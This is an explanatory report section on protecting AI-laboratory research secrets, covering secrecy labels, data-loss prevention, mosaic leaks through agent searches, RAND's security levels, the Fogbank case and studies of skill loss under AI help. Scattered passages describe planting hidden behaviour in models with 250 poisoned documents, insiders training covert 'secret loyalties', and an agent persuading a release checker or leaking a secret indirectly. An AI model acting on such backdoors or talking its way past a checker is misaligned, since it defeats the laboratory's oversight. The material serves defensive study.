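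Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could slow the spread of secrecy labels. They gave teams of 5 to 20 agents 20-step tasks, marked some steps as secret, and let labels rise but never fall. Labels spread less when agents could pass material directly to one another than when it went through a coordinator, which picked up every label on the way. Giving all the secret steps to a few agents also helped.

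Direct links create more work for the laboratory, which has to monitor each one. Five agents that can all reach one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues found that labels kept spreading even with the ideal arrangement, so they concluded that a laboratory must sometimes lower them. They used random tasks and no language models, and plan to test real workloads.

Lowering a label is risky because a mistake releases a secret. *SafeFlow* (2026) keeps each label until the file meets a written release rule. It doesn't accept a model's own explanation as grounds for removing a label, since an agent could then get a file released by writing a persuasive reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much secret information each file contains. A program that drew on one line of a recipe might then get a much lower grade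 than a copy of the whole recipe.

The government classifies records faster than it declassifies them. In 2021, 1,917 federal employees worked on declassification, and ISOO still thought it likely that nobody would ever review most digital classified records. A laboratory would probably have to automate most releases, which would again expose it to the classifier's mistakes.

Label inheritance also misses secrets made entirely from public material. If an agent read only published papers and worked out a better version of the attention formula, its file would be labelled public. A laboratory can prevent that by labelling everything its research agents write at least "internal", but a classifier or a person would still need to notice that this file deserves more protection.

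### Checking what leaves

Data-loss prevention can enforce these labels at the laboratory's boundary and limit how much data leaves. If each account could send out only one megabyte a day, a thief would need about 274 years to remove 100 gigabytes of records with one account, or almost three years with 100 accounts. The limit wouldn't stop a short secret from leaving in one email. But a laboratory can't limit how much an engineer remembers, so bulk theft of records may be easier to stop than leaks from staff, as long as the thief can't get around the checkpoint.

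Tests of data-loss prevention for agents are still uneven. *Gate AI* (2026), a report by the maker of one filter, says that published results rely on improvised data, undisclosed thresholds and inconsistent definitions. The maker keeps its own detector secret, so outsiders can't fully check its results either. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, argues that a complete test would cover agents' search queries, reasoning and messages to each other as well as their final answers, and check whether the agents could still do their jobs. Few tests cover more than two or three of these.

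Some of the more independent evidence comes from the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as customer support, with no attacker involved. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely, so a filter has to catch accidental leaks by agents as well as theft.

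Telling a model who may see what is also unreliable. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested whether language models respect employees' access rights when answering questions about company data, and found large differences between models. An internal assistant that can read every file therefore needs a separate program to check each user's rights.

A laboratory might also use models to watch for insider theft. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten models on an invented company with two guilty employees. Eight of the ten got the same score for their final verdicts, because each caught both employees and wrongly accused the victim of a phone scam. That score did not reflect how often the models had earlier raised false alarms about the ordinary activity used as a baseline. Among these eight, Llama 3.3 70B did so about 81% of the time, while the others stayed close to 2%.

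### Harmless files that add up to a secret

Some secrets are spread across several files. For example, one agent's log might give a batch size, another might show how many chips a run used, and an expense report might give the dates. Together they may reveal the size of an unreleased model. Inherited labels don't help, because if all three files are labelled "internal", the combination is labelled "internal" too. Checking every combination is impractical, since a million files make about 500 billion pairs alone.

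*MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies how research agents that read private documents can leak their contents through web searches. Each search may look innocent, but someone who sees them all can work out what the documents contain. An AI laboratory's agent might look up why a certain training method is unstable, the memory limits of a particular chip, and then ways to sort training text by difficulty. Anyone who logs those searches could guess a good deal about the laboratory's next training recipe.

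*MosaicLeaks* reduces the leak by training the agent against a second model, which sees only the agent's outside searches and tries to infer the private information from them. The agent loses reward for the searches that help the second model most. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) has agents either consider what the person asking might be trying to piece together or vote on whether to answer.

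A laboratory could also track everything each account has received, instead of judging files one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar measure, automatic alerts when someone repeatedly copies material from several restricted areas to the same place. A patient thief who uses several accounts could still avoid triggering an alert.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A filter that looks for the step size "0.0003" will miss "3e-4", "three ten-thousandths" and "half of 0.0006". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a better method, which tracks the protected records an agent has touched and gives them to a checking model along with the outgoing message. The checker can then recognise a paraphrase by comparing the message with those records. It answers only "safe" or "blocked", because giving a reason could reveal protected information.

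Even the checker's decision to block or allow a message could be useful to a thief. If he can make an agent send ten messages, each with a different step size, and the checker blocks only one, he has probably found the right value. The laboratory would have to limit repeated attempts or treat them as an alarm.

A model can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote a story after being given a secret word and told not to reveal it. A second model, given the word and two stories, could often pick the right story. When the instruction to hide the word was stronger, some models avoided its subject so carefully that the second model picked the wrong story more than half the time, so reversing its choice was a better guide than chance. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

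Guessing which of two words inspired a story is much easier than recovering a training recipe. But some research secrets amount to a yes or no, such as whether a costly experiment worked. The only sure way to keep an agent from leaking such a secret is to withhold it from the agent or prevent the agent from writing to the outside.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine these measures into five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. The table lists the measures that matter most for research records.

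| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures for research records | Effect on work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitored computers, and internal AI systems kept off the public internet | Minimal |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal labels, restrictions on labelled files, data-loss prevention, codenamed compartments | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
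| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | File tainting in the kernel, separate encryption keys for each compartment, no outside AI coding assistants | Much more friction |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings and networks, with staff confined to one compartment | Severe, with security ahead of convenience |

At level 4, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, marks anything made from a secret file and blocks copies to unapproved places. The kernel handles every request to open or save a file, so the rules apply even to programs that try to ignore them.

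Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr. Chen, an invented researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret recipe depends on it. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team's leader gives her a summary. At level 3, someone with access writes a version without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two compartments. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her documents inherit the material's export restrictions. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her answer arrives on a storage device that two people have to handle together.

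The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the burden, though both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be burdensome. The framework gives no figure for lost productivity and leaves each company to decide what its insights are worth.

The approval work is easier to estimate if agents replace Dr. Chen. Suppose 30,000 agents each need one answer a day from another compartment, and two people spend ten minutes each approving it. That comes to 10,000 hours of work a day, or 1,250 full-time approvers. A laboratory could automate the approvals, but its most valuable compartments would then depend on a classifier that misses one secret in twenty. It could instead let agents read across compartments, but then one stolen account would again give access to many projects.

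File tainting has a similar problem. If all the agents use the same model server, that server handles text from every compartment, and the kernel can't determine which compartment's secrets are in a given reply. The laboratory would have to run separate servers for each compartment. This fits the level 4 advice to share as little as possible between compartments, but it leaves chips idle whenever one compartment has little work. A large AI laboratory can easily comply with the ban on outside coding assistants because it can use its own models. A smaller company that relies on another company's model would lose its research agents unless it could run an open-weight model itself.

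Agents are easier than people to confine to a single compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such confinement especially hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas and can't forget what they learned in their last job. A laboratory can start a new agent with no memory of other projects, give it access to one compartment and shut it down afterwards. Somebody with wider access would still have to combine ideas across compartments, because such an agent can't.

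## When only a few supervisors understand the research

A laboratory that wants to keep its secrets will let as few people as possible combine results from different compartments. In Dean's scenario, the number of people with access to the main secrets falls from about 2,000 to around 100. The people who still have access direct research that they no longer do themselves. Each knows more about the laboratory's plans than a typical researcher does today, but most of the detail is in the agents' records.

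### Fewer people to recruit

A smaller group is less likely to leak secrets by accident. If each person has a 0.1% chance of accidentally revealing an important secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% with 2,000 people and 10% with 100.

A spy who chooses his targets benefits more from the change. If he can approach 50 people a year and each approach has a 1% chance of success, his chance of recruiting someone is about 39% whether the laboratory has 2,000 insiders or 100, because his time limits how many he can approach. But a recruit from the smaller group can tell him much more. A rival that hires one of the 100 gets the same benefit without breaking the law.

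The laboratory can also look after 100 people much better than 2,000. Having one security officer for every five insiders would take 20 officers instead of 400. If training raises each person's chance of reporting a spy's approach from 10% to 30%, a spy who approaches five of them has an 83% chance of being reported, up from 41%. So having fewer insiders probably makes the laboratory safer overall, as long as it spends some of what it saves on protecting them.

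Departures do more harm, though. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 projects and each supervisor has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. If only one person understands each project, about six projects a year lose their only expert. If two people understand each, about one project a year loses both. With three, about one project every seven years loses all of them. The last two figures hold only if people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together.

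### When the records are the only copy

If someone wiped a research server today, the engineers who did the work could rebuild a good deal of it from memory. Once agents do the work and supervisors read only summaries, the files may be the only full record of it.

Security specialists try to protect three properties of data: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody secretly changes it) and availability (it is there when needed). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets too little attention in AI. Measures that protect one property can weaken another. This table shows what happens if each copy of the records has an independent 5% chance of being destroyed and a 5% chance of being stolen.

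| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

Encrypting the extra copies removes most of the added risk of theft, but then whoever destroys the keys destroys the knowledge.

Tampering is harder to notice than deletion. Suppose an intruder edits one log so that a change that lowered a model's loss appears to have raised it. An engineer who ran the experiment might remember the real result, but if an agent ran it, the next agent would read the false log and drop a good idea. If the laboratory trains new models on its own transcripts, an intruder could also add text that teaches them bad behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion weights.

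A laboratory can make edits visible with a chain of fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different number. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the program and hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. Anyone who alters entry 500 has to recompute every later fingerprint, and the last one will no longer match an outsider's copy. The fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long and contains no know-how, so the laboratory can share it safely. The laboratory can tell from the chain that someone changed an entry, but it needs an unaltered copy to restore it.

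The laboratory can also lose the agent. A serious flaw, a court order or a supplier's decision could suddenly take a model out of use, along with the skill in its weights. A newer model could read the old transcripts, but if only weaker models were available, people would have to do more of the work.

Supervisors might work less well without agents than the laboratory expects. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last phase, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, and their speed with AI overstated how fast they could work without it. The weaker puzzlers may have asked for help more often, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence that AI help reduced their skill. But a laboratory that judged its supervisors by what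 they produce with agents would also overestimate what they could do alone.

### How the United States lost the recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s but later struggled to make it again. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish old W76s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The factory was gone too, except for a small pilot plant.

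NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and consider an easier substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. NNSA moved funds to other warheads, ran out of money for the pilot plant after 2003, and resumed the work in 2004. It also put off the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead, NNSA had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

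In May 2006, the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General warned in *W76 Life Extension Project* (2006) that NNSA might miss its target for the first refurbished warhead. In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, about eight years after NNSA had decided to make Fogbank again.

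GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, not including the new factory. Fixing production cost $22 million, the substitute cost $23 million, and keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited cost $24 million. The $92 million figure that sometimes appears counts the substitute twice.

The surviving records were enough to restart production of Fogbank but not to get the product right. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a Los Alamos laboratory journal article on how staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The result was too pure, so they had to change the process to restore an essential impurity.

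Sources disagree about how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), from the American think tank Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reproduces NNSA's reply to the auditors. NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to restart production. The think tank read the audit as evidence of mismanagement, not of missing expertise. GAO found that the factory's one-year delay matched the warhead's almost exactly. Bad management therefore explains much of the missed date, but NNSA needed those two years of practice only because the people who knew the process had left.

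An AI laboratory with full transcripts would be much better off than NNSA, since agents record even the details that nobody thinks important. A laboratory that had deleted its old transcripts and lost the supervisors who read them would be closer to NNSA's position. Its training recipe would still work, but nobody would know why it contained a certain odd setting until someone changed that setting or moved the recipe to new chips.

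### Do people keep the skill when AI does the work?

Supervisors could be the laboratory's backup if they kept learning while agents did the research. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to this with 52 software developers, 29 of whom had been coding for at least seven years. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

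The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the group without, and was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding because people need these skills to check an AI's work. The gap was largest on debugging, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But people chose their own patterns, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

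Students who use AI when writing code may be unable to recall it even right after handing it in. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 programming students, 48% of those who used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those who worked without it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

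Results from other trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those given an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without it. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked for explanations. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which help improved immediate results but lowered later scores without help by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions.

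These experiments measured learning over minutes or days. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide evidence over months from colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for growths with a camera, sometimes with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

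The study covered 19 doctors and compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between the periods. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concluded that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

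| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The inexperienced doctors' gain with AI didn't clearly last. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

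Nobody in these studies was directing research agents. Supervisors of agents may lose more skill than doctors who use AI, because a doctor still holds the instrument and looks at the screen, while a supervisor may never see the code an agent wrote. But a supervisor who reads the results of a hundred experiments a month may get better at judging results than someone who runs three by hand.

Supervisors at leading laboratories are also unusually skilled, which may protect them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest that the competitions select people who use AI to help practise rather than to avoid practising.

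The evidence gives more reason to worry about future supervisors than about current ones, who learned by doing the work that agents now do. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this the skill pipeline problem. It cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. The data don't show that AI caused the fall.

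Training replacements would also undo some of the security gain. If a laboratory has 100 supervisors, 15% of them leave each year, and a new one needs five years of practice, it must have about 75 people in training at any time. Those trainees can't learn the work without seeing some of its secrets.

### Power over the organisation

Suppose only five people understand how a laboratory built its newest model. The chief executive, the board and government inspectors would depend on those five to explain what the model can do and why it failed a test. The five could hide a problem, or win concessions by threatening to leave.

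They could also change the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to work covertly for a person or group across many situations. They name insiders among the possible attackers, but their main example is a foreign intelligence operation, and they think current models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated version. An insider would be more likely to succeed if few colleagues understood the training well enough to notice.

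A common reply is that secret work normally has only a few well-informed supervisors. Weapons programmes and intelligence agencies have long divided information into compartments so that only a few people know about the whole project.

The comparison is fair, but those programmes also needed thousands of people, any of whom could refuse an order or report it. An agent may refuse too, but the people in charge of it can rewrite its instructions or retrain it. Government secrets also have outside inspectors with the right to examine them, which makes compartments much less worrying. The GAO auditors interviewed officials at the weapons laboratories, toured the factories, and wrote a classified report on Fogbank and the B61 bomb before they published the open one. METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, depended on the companies' cooperation.

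Complete research records would help such an inspector, but only if the five supervisors can't alter them. A chain of fingerprints would reveal changes if the inspector held the latest fingerprint, though it couldn't show that the original entries were true.

### Spreading the knowledge again

One remedy is to rotate supervisors between projects, so that more than one person understands each project and a newcomer might notice something that her predecessor had hidden. But rotation weakens compartments, because people remember their old projects. A supervisor who moves every six months has seen six projects after three years. If her know-how about a project loses half its value every eight months after she leaves it, the six together are worth about 2.4 current projects to a spy, compared with one if she had never moved.

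Each time a supervisor moves, she also has to hand over the project. She can explain it to her successor in person, which takes time but leaves no file, or write notes, which would be as useful to a thief as to the successor.

A laboratory could also require supervisors to write down why they chose each line of research and why they distrusted a result. This would preserve knowledge that agents' records mostly lack and help a board or an inspector check the decisions. But it would also put in writing what a thief most needs to overtake the laboratory. If 100 supervisors each wrote 500 words a week for 50 weeks, they would produce about 15 megabytes of text a year, which could fit in a single email. Those explanations would need tighter protection than the transcripts, perhaps in an offline archive that several people have to open together.

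Supervisors could get some of the benefit without keeping the text. Before reading an agent's result, a supervisor could write down what she expects and why, then compare her note with the result and delete the note. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this kind of effort helps people learn, although nobody seems to have tested it on research supervisors. The supervisor would be better informed and the laboratory would have no extra file to guard, but it would lose her reasoning if she left.
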